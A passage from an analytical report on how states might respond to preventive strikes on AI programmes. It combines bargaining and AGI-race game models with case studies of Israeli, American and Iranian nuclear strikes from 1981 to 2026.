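Fear of the next attack makes a stable outcome less likely. Powell shows that an advantage to striking first causes war through the same mechanism as a rising rival, because a state that waits gives the other side the chance to strike first. If war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over, no deal can hold once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out a deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of striking first,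 it did not become a concern until late in the crisis. He thinks such advantages usually narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other causes of war more dangerous.

### Rebuilding that the attacker cannot see

In the simplest models, power shifts without any government choosing it, as when one economy grows faster than another. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, its threat of preventive war deters the investment, and peace prevails.

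A government that can arm without its rival seeing may be tempted to do so, and to reveal the new capability only once it is complete. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. A successful strike on an AI programme would create the same problem, because the target would have strong reason to rebuild in secret, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

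Suppose the attacker would lose 100 units if a secret programme succeeded and 10 units if it struck again, and it expects another strike to work. It gains by striking whenever it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 10%. A government that acted on odds just above that level would be wrong about nine times in ten. In those cases, a target that had given up its programme would be attacked again anyway, and would learn that giving up does not bring safety. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that inspections after a strike could matter as much as the damage.

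Uncertainty can also discourage war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states foresee the shift. A government that doubts AI would bring much power therefore has a reason to wait, although doubt about whether a rival is rebuilding can provoke a strike. Governments would probably have many doubts of both kinds after a strike.

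### When the struck state retaliates

The bargaining model concentrates on the attacker's motive. A simpler calculation describes the target's choice. Let B be the benefit of restoring deterrence, q the chance that retaliation leads to general war, and L the loss in that war. The target retaliates if

B > q × L

With B = 10 and L = 200, it retaliates only if q is below 5%. The numbers in this example are in arbitrary units and illustrate how the answer changes with circumstances.

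| Circumstances of the strike | B | Highest q at which the target retaliates (L = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, no deaths, attacker offers a way out | 4 | 2% |
| Known to other governments, few deaths | 10 | 5% |
| Public and humiliating, many deaths | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with more strikes expected | 50 | 25% |

Publicity raises B because other rivals are watching. Fearon observes that a government may choose a costly war if a concession would make it look weak in later disputes. Small states sometimes fight wars they expect to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to show that they are hard to subjugate. Humiliation can also threaten a government at home. Powell describes a case where the faction in power prefers war because victory would help it stay in power, even though a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. Deaths from the strike would add to both the international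 and the domestic pressure to fight.

A secret strike lowers B because the target can pretend nothing happened. Offering the target a way out, such as limits that bind both countries, also lowers B because it provides some of the safety the target would otherwise seek by retaliating.

Fear of further strikes can also raise the risk of general war that a target will accept in order to retaliate. If the target thinks that doing nothing also risks general war, because the attacker will return, only the additional risk counts against retaliating. Suppose the chance of war is 4% if the target does nothing and 8% if it retaliates. Retaliation then adds 4 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 8 units when L is 200. A government with B = 10 would retaliate, although 8% is above its original limit of 5%.

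The target can also choose the size of its reply. A heavy reply might bring a benefit of 20 with a 15% chance of war, for a net loss of 10. A token reply might bring a benefit of only 6 with a 1% chance of war, for a net gain of 4. Doing nothing brings zero, so the token reply is best. A government that calculates this way could therefore choose the limited reply that a stable outcome allows.

The attacker must then make the same calculation about its own response, and the exchange stops when one side decides the next step is not worth the risk. Between nuclear-armed states L is enormous, which favours stopping. If L were 2,000 instead of 200, a government with B = 10 would retaliate only if q were below 0.5%. But no intelligence service can distinguish a 0.5% chance of war from a 2% chance. Leaders would have to guess, and two governments that both underestimated q could keep retaliating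 well after either should have stopped.

### Why one quiet aftermath proves little

Suppose, again only for illustration, that each strike carries a 5% chance of uncontrolled war. The chance of avoiding war through ten strikes is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one war is about 40%. A policy of repeated strikes could therefore be dangerous even if each strike seemed fairly safe.

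The absence of a wider war after a first strike is only weak evidence that the policy is safe. A first strike would avoid wider war 95% of the time if the risk per strike were 5%, and still 70% of the time if the risk were 30%. An observer who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should, after one strike without a wider war, put the chance of the lower risk at only about 58%.

The calculation assumes that each strike carries the same risk of war. If the risk doubled with each strike, because the target grew angrier and its sites needed heavier attacks, the chance of war over four strikes would be 59%. If it halved each time, as both sides learnt what the other would tolerate, the chance would be about 10% even over ten strikes. The models do not show which pattern is more realistic.

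Stopping an AI programme might take many strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage is likely to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. It also argues that eventual escalation is quite plausible unless the rivals reduce the threat they pose to each other.

A state could also choose war deliberately. Powell describes how a state may spend so much, year after year, on protecting the status quo that a war to remove the threat looks cheaper. An attacker that expected to have to keep repeating its strikes might reason the same way, and try to force a change of government or occupy territory.

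### Game models of the AGI race

RAND has published two game models of the race to AGI, both built on the prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the dilemma with nuclear weapons. A state spends 1 to build them, and a state that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival, for a net gain of 1. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, both get 0. Each state does better by building whatever the other does, but when both build, they end up worse off than if neither had.

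*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies this structure to the United States and China. In the simplest version, they play once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither country would gain by stopping alone. This resembles the tabletop exercises in which both sides kept sabotaging each other, but the single-round game doesn't cover what happens after the sabotage, because neither side can respond.

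Root then adds "wonder weapons" an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation against the spread of the technology appear only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that do not do what their makers intend.

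The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. Fearon's example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, may explain this. The prospect of punishment deters neither of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. A weapon that permanently removed a rival from the contest would also remove the threat of punishment.

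Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two identical countries would race rather than proceed carefully. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. One country gets AGI first and wins a prize W, while the other receives R. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

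A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(W − R) and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c exceeds the gain, it is a coordination game with one equilibrium in which both are cautious and another in which both accelerate. With the invented values W = 100, R = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, and one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

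| Shared cost c | This country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cautious | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Cautious | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When c is 30, its best choice is to match its rival. In all the games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too.

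Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and careful development yields more in the meantime. In the case above with c = 10, suppose careful development yields 5 more per round than accelerating alone. If each country must keep to its chosen pace until AGI arrives, both can remain cautious as long as the chance of AGI in any round is below one third.

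This model does not include attacks, but it implies that a strike could make mutual restraint easier for as long as the setback lasts, because the setback makes AGI less likely in the next round. That benefit would disappear if the attacker kept racing.

The limits that Abraham and colleagues list are especially serious when predicting what follows a strike. They assume that both countries have the same payoffs, information and view of the risks, and that they decide at the same moment. After a strike, only one country would have lost its data centres, and it would be choosing its reply to something its rival had already done.

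A third model shows how much can depend on one assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, success must be worth about 122 when π is 90%, and 9,100 when π is 10%. The threat of retaliation keeps the peace by raising this threshold.

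The paper finds no such restraint in the AGI race because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and leave it unable to retaliate, so waiting makes a player no safer. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If so, the loser could still retaliate, and players would again have a reason to hold back.

### What the models cannot settle

Many states have faced a rising rival they did not trust without ever fighting it. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions said to explain war must also exist between states that stay at peace. If those conditions appeared only before wars, governments would recognise the dangerous cases and either remove the cause or become uncertain again. A model can therefore identify a dangerous kind of situation without showing which crisis of that kind will end in war.

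Fearon notes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that long wars in which neither side can trust the other often end in negotiated settlements. The commitment problem therefore also makes peace look harder to restore than it often is, since it implies that such wars should continue until one side is beaten, as when the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Second World War. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of war over AGI is at least compatible with these negotiated endings.

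Leaders may not learn from a strike in the way the models require. A rational government should lower its estimate of its chances of winning a war when an opponent stands firm, because firmness suggests hidden strength. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of leaders doing this in an international crisis, although they often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. A strike might therefore convince the target that its attacker is determined without making the target less confident of winning.

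Finally, no model gives a value for q, the chance that retaliation leads to general war. The closest thing to a measurement is the record of how governments responded when a rival attacked their nuclear programmes.

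## Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007: strikes that drew no military reply

Israel bombed and destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981 and a Syrian one in September 2007. Neither government retaliated. People who think a preventive strike need not lead to war cite these two cases most often. But Iraq and Syria held back for different reasons, and Iraq spent the next decade secretly building a larger nuclear programme.

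### Two raids on Osirak

Iraq agreed to buy its main reactor, Osirak, from France in 1975. According to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq had wanted a type that could make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France would sell only a research reactor that was much worse at making it. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still described the purchase as a step towards "an Arab atomic weapon". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), which draws on captured Iraqi records, reports that he told party officials in March 1979 that a nuclear weapon would cancel out Israel's and allow a long conventional war to win back Arab land.

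Iran attacked the site first, bombing it with two jets on 30 September 1980, eight days into the Iran–Iraq War. Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012) reproduces a CIA report from the next day, according to which the bombs hit only secondary buildings. About 400 French staff left the country, but some came back early in 1981 and began repairs. The raid is weak evidence about retaliation because Iran and Iraq were already at war.

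On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun operating. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA reported that the strike had destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room but had done little or no damage to many underground parts. The agency thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years.

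Amos Yadlin (2018) writes in *The Begin Doctrine* that Israel's government had decided not to claim responsibility for the 1981 raid, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin did so anyway, apparently because an election was near. Yadlin flew in the raid and was head of Israeli military intelligence in 2007. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*, quotes Begin's promise that "we shall defend our people with all the means at our disposal". The policy that Israel will not let hostile states develop nuclear weapons, which amounted to a public warning of more strikes, has been called the Begin Doctrine ever since.

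Israel faced mild diplomatic penalties. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* recounts that the United States suspended deliveries of fighter jets to Israel, but within days Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn the raid harshly and "draw the line on punishment". The dispute later continued at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The American delegation walked out in September 1982 after a vote against Israel's credentials, and the United States resumed full participation the following February.

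Iraq's own response was diplomatic too. It negotiated directly with the United States and accepted a UN Security Council resolution that condemned Israel and asked Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. The CIA called this a moderate performance, but thought Saddam soon lost the credit for it when he appealed for foreign help to arm the Arabs with nuclear weapons. The appeal made Iraq's Western suppliers more aware of the risks of helping it.

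According to Yadlin, Iraq did not respond with force because it was fighting an all-out war with Iran and had neither a border with Israel nor missiles that could reach it. Saddam also believed that Israel would answer an Arab attack with nuclear threats. A public and humiliating strike should have given him a strong motive to retaliate, but he had almost nothing to retaliate with. His restraint is poor evidence of how a government that does have the means would respond. It also did not mean that he had accepted the loss.

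### Whether the strike stopped an Iraqi bomb

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued more carefully that the delay was just long enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections stopped him from building one.

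Reiter reports both claims and rejects them, starting with the reactor. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kg of plutonium, and Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb that used so little. Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make varied widely.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
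| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still, and thought that one warhead's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, in a building where French technicians worked every day. If they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel. France was also planning to switch to a fuel that was less useful for making plutonium and could not itself be used in a bomb.

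Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), using newer Iraqi sources, concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain the experience it would need if it later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected.

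Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, citing the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist. Several people with knowledge of the programme have accused Hamza of exaggeration or worse. Braut-Hegghammer found that political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", as quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*.

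They agree that Saddam's commitment to nuclear weapons grew after the strike. In September 1981 he brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom the regime had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had renounced nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Iraq continued its weapons work elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their sites.

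According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are probably rough, since the same round numbers appear in a participant's recollection quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Operation Opera*.

Spending is also a poor measure of progress. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq studied a secret replacement for Osirak but dropped it in 1988 for lack of resources. Iraq put most of its effort into enriching uranium. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb. The former weapons inspector David Albright thought it would have had enough for two by 1995.

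Defenders of the raid can cite the same dates. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of it Reiter considers the best, argues that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because the loss of Osirak had forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium. A writer in Israel Hayom adds that Saddam's recorded talk of nuclear weapons as a key part of Iraqi strategy seems to stop after the strike. This second argument is weak, because the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors* (1981) describes a recording from October 1981, after the strike, in which Saddam explains why he is pursuing nuclear weapons.

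Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer make the stronger case about what the strike caused. Osirak was an unlikely route to an early bomb, and the programme that replaced it was larger, better hidden and directed at a weapon. Pollack is right that Saddam had no bomb in 1991, but a large part of the reason is that Saddam chose to invade Kuwait in August 1990. If he had waited five years, Israel might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq even though its raid had gone almost perfectly.

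The secrecy also helps explain why Israel did not strike again in the 1980s. In June 1983, almost two years after Jafar's return, the CIA still had not identified a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a strike can create a false sense of security in this way. A rival that cannot see the rebuilding has no target and may see no reason to look for one, so several years can pass without fighting even though the dispute is no closer to a settlement.

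### The missiles of 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 Scud missiles with conventional warheads at Israel. They damaged some 4,000 buildings and injured several hundred people. Twenty Israelis died, nearly all from heart attacks or the misuse of gas masks. Iraq also fired at Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona, and described that attack as revenge for the destruction of its own reactor.

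If the missile attacks were retaliation for Osirak, the strike did lead to escalation, ten years later. That depends on whether Iraq would have fired the missiles if Israel had never bombed the reactor. Yadlin thinks it probably would have, because Saddam wanted to provoke Israel into joining the war and so drive Arab states out of the American-led coalition. The captured records partly support him. They show hostility to Israel from well before 1981, and Saddam's belief that his chemical weapons would deter a nuclear response. Osirak seems to have influenced the choice of one target and the language of the announcement, but not the decision to attack Israel.

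The missiles therefore do not count as delayed escalation. But another strike on Iraq's nuclear programme did follow within ten years. The coalition bombed Iraq's nuclear sites from January 1991, nine years and seven months after the Israeli raid, although the Gulf War was about Kuwait.

### Al Kibar

Syria was a harder test than Iraq because it could have fought back. In the summer of 2006, Israeli military intelligence noticed an isolated building at Al Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, doubted that Syria knew how to build a reactor. That doubt ended in March 2007, when his agents copied files from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief, who was visiting Vienna. The files showed a close copy of a North Korean reactor.

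In *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*, Ori Wertman (2022) reconstructed what followed, partly from interviews with Yadlin and Ehud Olmert, the prime minister at the time. The main worry was war, because Syria bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons. Its ally Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had fired rockets into Israel for 34 days the previous summer.

Olmert first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, thinking that Syria would not dare to retaliate against the United States. But Michael Hayden, the CIA director at the time, later told Ynetnews that his analysts had convinced him an American strike would lead President Bashar al-Assad to start an all-out war. Hayden now says they were wrong. Bush chose diplomacy in July, and Olmert told him Israel would act alone.

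Barak, who had become Israel's defence minister in June, rejected the first two plans he saw. One was discreet enough to avoid a military reply but might have left the reactor standing. The other would have destroyed the reactor but made war quite likely. He sent the planners back to find a better option.

On the night of 6 September 2007, eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor with 17 tons of bombs. The pilots had orders not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless they interfered. Estimates of the number of workers killed range from 10 to three dozen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike*. Within hours, Yadlin reported that Israel had detected no Syrian preparations for a military response.

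Syria's account of the strike changed over the next few weeks. The government first said that its air defences had driven the Israeli planes away. Hersh reports in *What Did Israel Bomb in Syria?* that a Syrian minister then admitted that the planes had fired live weapons, but denied that they had caused any damage. On 1 October Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an "unused military building". He reserved the right to retaliate, but Syria never did.

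There is no sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor, but it kept inspectors away, and in 2010 The Wall Street Journal's *Break the Silence on Syria's Nuclear Program* criticised Assad for still obstructing the IAEA. Civil war then broke out, and Yadlin wrote in 2018 that it had ruled out a new programme for decades.

| Question | Iraq after June 1981 | Syria after September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target reply with force within weeks? | No | No |
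| Did the exchange grow? | No | No |
| Did the target rebuild? | Yes, in secret and by a different technical route | No sign of it by 2018 |
| Did another strike, or a war over the programme, follow within ten years? | Yes, a strike in 1991, during a war over Kuwait | No |

Syria is the clearer example of a stable outcome, but even there the civil war probably did as much as the bombing to keep Syria from restarting its nuclear programme.

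### How silence helped Syria to avoid a reply

Israel did not admit to the Syrian strike until 2018. Yadlin says this silence gave Assad "room for denial". Before the attack, Israeli military psychologists who had studied Assad for years advised that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit, according to The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria*.

The plan worked because Assad had his own reasons to keep quiet. Syria had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and had hidden the reactor from inspectors. He could not properly denounce the attack without explaining what Israel had destroyed. The Jerusalem Post reports that few people in the Syrian government and armed forces knew what the site was, so few could have demanded revenge for it. As long as Israel said nothing, Assad could avoid choosing between a war he might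 lose and a public show of weakness.

Hersh writes that reports of a bombed reactor flooded American and European media within days of the 2007 strike. Israel withheld only an official claim of responsibility, and that seems to have been enough to avoid a Syrian military reply. The American and Israeli governments kept up an almost total news blackout for seven months, which also reduced foreign criticism. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts the outcry of 1981 with the near absence of such criticism in 2007, and suggests that governments may have held back because they had so little information.

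Most of this evidence comes from the people who planned the strike, who have good reason to think well of their plan. In their favour, Wertman records that Yadlin made the prediction to the cabinet on the eve of the attack, when others expected worse. Even after the strike, Brookings' *The Lesson of September 6* described some kind of Syrian retaliation as "all but certain". But Assad had other reasons for restraint. Like his father, he had kept the border with Israel quiet, and he may have judged that he would lose a war whatever Israel said in public.

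Iraq offers little help in separating these explanations. It also did not retaliate, even though Begin boasted about the 1981 raid, but it had no good way to do so. Israel's silence could therefore have helped prevent retaliation only in Syria's case. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* noted that Syria stayed silent when Israel took responsibility. By then the reactor had been gone for more than ten years, and Assad was fighting a civil war.

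### What would hold for a great power's AI programme

Israel was stronger than its target in both cases, and neither target had nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do. Iraq's restraint is therefore almost no guide to how the United States or China would respond. Syria's is more relevant, because Assad had missiles and chose not to use them. A great power might make the same choice for fear of nuclear war, but it would also be more confident that it could retaliate without being crushed.

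Each country also lost a single building that it could not replace alone. The CIA thought France could rebuild Osirak within three years, but France refused, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay, and Iraq never got its reactor back. Syria had relied on North Korea. A leading AI power, by contrast, has several large sites and its own engineers. Braut-Hegghammer argues that a state with advanced nuclear technology would rebuild faster than a beginner. It would also want to rebuild more, because it has already invested so much and powerful people have a stake in the work. The same is probably true of AI. But few companies make the specialised chips, so a country that had to import them might be unable to rebuild, as Iraq was.

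Of the features these two raids shared, a low death toll is the one a strike on an AI programme is most likely to repeat. The raid on Osirak killed 11 people, and the raid on Al Kibar killed perhaps three times as many at most. A strike on a remote data centre might kill no more than that.

An attacker would be much less likely to stop after one strike on an AI programme than Israel was after bombing each reactor. Israel had to strike before each reactor began operating, because bombing it later could have spread radiation over a wide area, and once the reactor was destroyed, Israel had no obvious target left. An attacker can bomb a data centre at any time without that danger, and can bomb its replacement too. The target would probably also have prepared for a strike. Yadlin observes that Israel's enemies learned from the two raids, and that Iran built a programme it could disperse, hide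 and protect.

The silence that followed the strike on Al Kibar would be hard to repeat after a strike on an AI programme. Al Kibar was a secret site in a closed military zone in the desert, and Syria was ashamed of it. The staff, customers and investors of a large commercial data centre would notice its destruction at once, and its government would have nothing to hide. A secret state project would be easier to deny, especially if it broke an agreement. A government that was building superintelligence after signing a treaty against it would be in much the same position as Assad, because it could not protest about the attack without admitting to the project.

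## Iran, 2025 and 2026: limited replies, then a long war

Unlike Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, Iran fought back when its enemies bombed its nuclear sites. It answered the American strikes of June 2025 with a single missile attack that it announced in advance, and a ceasefire began two days after the strikes. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again, killed Iran's supreme leader and started a war that was still going on in early December 2026.

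### The Twelve-Day War

Iran's nuclear programme depended on plants that enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A power station needs uranium enriched to about 4 or 5%, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. By June 2025 Iran had a large stock enriched to 60%. Iran said it wanted only nuclear energy, and American intelligence agencies did not think it was building a weapon.

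On 12 June the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to meet its obligations to inspectors. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place.

Israel attacked military as well as nuclear sites, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. About 30 people died in Israel and, by the Iranian government's count, more than 1,000 died in Iran. Israel and Iran were at war from the start, and only the American part of the conflict stayed small.

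The United States joined on 22 June by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The operation lasted 25 minutes and included 14 very large bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Several people close to President Trump had warned him against a war with Iran.

### How Iran's reply stayed small

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on the day of the strikes that the mission was not about regime change. Trump made this less clear within hours by asking on social media why there should not be a change of regime. Still, Iran's leaders had some reason to think that the United States would stop if Iran did not escalate.

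Iran chose a target that it could hit without killing many people. Al Udeid in Qatar is the largest American base in the Middle East, but the United States had already moved most of its aircraft away. On 23 June Iran warned of an attack and then fired 14 missiles at the base. Iran's Supreme National Security Council pointed out that the Americans had dropped the same number of bombs. Air defences stopped nearly all the missiles, and nobody died.

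Trump called Iran's attack on an American base a weak response, thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel, although he could have treated the attack as a reason to strike again. When Israel prepared to respond to an alleged Iranian violation of the ceasefire on 24 June, he publicly told it to bring its pilots home.

Both governments could claim success. Iran's leaders could say they had answered the United States bomb for bomb, and Trump could say Iran had done no harm. In the simple model of retaliation, a government that fears general war does best to make a token reply, and Iran's reply was close to that.

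The outcome in the summer of 2025 was weak evidence that the warnings had been exaggerated. No American had died, oil was still leaving the Persian Gulf, and Iran's allies had mostly stayed out of the fighting. But Israel had been bombing Iran for ten days before Iran attacked Al Udeid, so Iran's leaders badly needed a ceasefire whatever the United States did. They had also chosen restraint in response to only one American attack, and could choose differently after another.

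### The damage and the missing uranium

American officials disagreed about how much the strikes had achieved.

| Source | Damage | Delay to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, on the night of the strikes | Enrichment sites "completely and totally obliterated" | No figure |
| Leaked report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Sites damaged but not destroyed | A few months |
| Pentagon assessment, July 2025 | Severe | About two years |
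| Israeli intelligence | Sites damaged, programme not destroyed | No figure |

The IAEA spoke of enormous damage. Iran at first called the damage superficial, and later admitted that it was serious.

The estimates of a few months and two years may be closer than they look, because the delay depends on what Iran wanted to do next. Replacing its whole enrichment industry would take years. Making one bomb from uranium already enriched to 60% would take much less work, if Iran still had the uranium and a small place to enrich it further.

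Nobody outside Iran knows whether it still has its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kg, which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency's estimate is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the IAEA cannot establish how much remains or where it is. Iran said before the American strikes that it had already moved material out of Fordow and Natanz.

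The strikes also disrupted the inspections that could have settled the matter. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. Iran and the agency reached an agreement in Cairo in September, and in November the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had visited many of the sites that had not been bombed. But Iran kept them out of the bombed sites, which they most needed to inspect.

Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025) reports that the IAEA's board then told Iran to account for its uranium and the bombed sites "without delay". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied in his *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025) that the attacks had caused the situation. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the IAEA could not inspect bombed sites until it had rules for doing so.

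Iran gained from this position because uncertainty about the uranium gave it something to bargain with. But it also reasonably feared that an inspector's report on what had survived would show Israel and the United States what was left to bomb. A strike can therefore make inspections riskier for the target just when the attacker needs them more.

### From the ceasefire to February 2026

The ceasefire held through the autumn, but Iran's position worsened. In September 2025 the UN restored the sanctions it had lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran's currency fell, then collapsed in December. Protests spread across the country, and in January 2026 the security forces killed thousands of people. Trump urged the protesters to take over and promised that help was on its way.

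The United States then assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pressed Trump for a joint attack aimed at Iran's leadership. Talks continued at the same time. Grossi met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva on 16 February and attended indirect negotiations between Iran and the United States the next day (IAEA, 2026).

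Evidence that Iran was rebuilding was weak. In February Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. He had earlier said the programme was gone, and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not expect Iran to be able to build such missiles before 2035. The IAEA had found no sign that Iran was making a weapon, but after eight months without access to the uranium it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it.

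In Debs and Monteiro's model, this kind of doubt can lead a state to strike on suspicion, and Iran was adding to it. In February Iran told the IAEA that normal inspection was "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it faced threats of attack. Without normal inspection, Iran would have had trouble proving that it was hiding nothing, even if that was true.

The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, two days after the latest negotiations in Geneva. Trump announced that the goal was to "eliminate imminent threats from the Iranian regime", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). A shorter note by the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists other aims he gave that day, including destroying Iran's missile industry and navy and weakening its allied militias. Trump and Netanyahu also warned of an Iranian nuclear weapon and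 called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

Israel's defence minister described the attack as pre-emptive. Trump said he thought Iran was about to attack first, but Senator Mark Warner, whom the administration had briefed beforehand, saw no evidence of this. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued instead that Israel was going to attack Iran anyway, and that Iran would then have retaliated against American bases. On that reasoning, Israel's preventive strike gave the United States a reason to strike pre-emptively.

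### The war of 2026

The opening attack killed Ali Khamenei, who had led Iran since 1989, and many other senior officials. According to the Associated Press, its targets were Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone sites and military airfields. On 2 March the IAEA had no indication that the attackers had hit a nuclear facility, but they bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites later in the month.

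Iran replied within hours, firing missiles and drones at Israel, and at American bases and civilian sites in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Iraq. Its drones also damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates. Iran then attacked ships and threatened others until traffic almost stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed.

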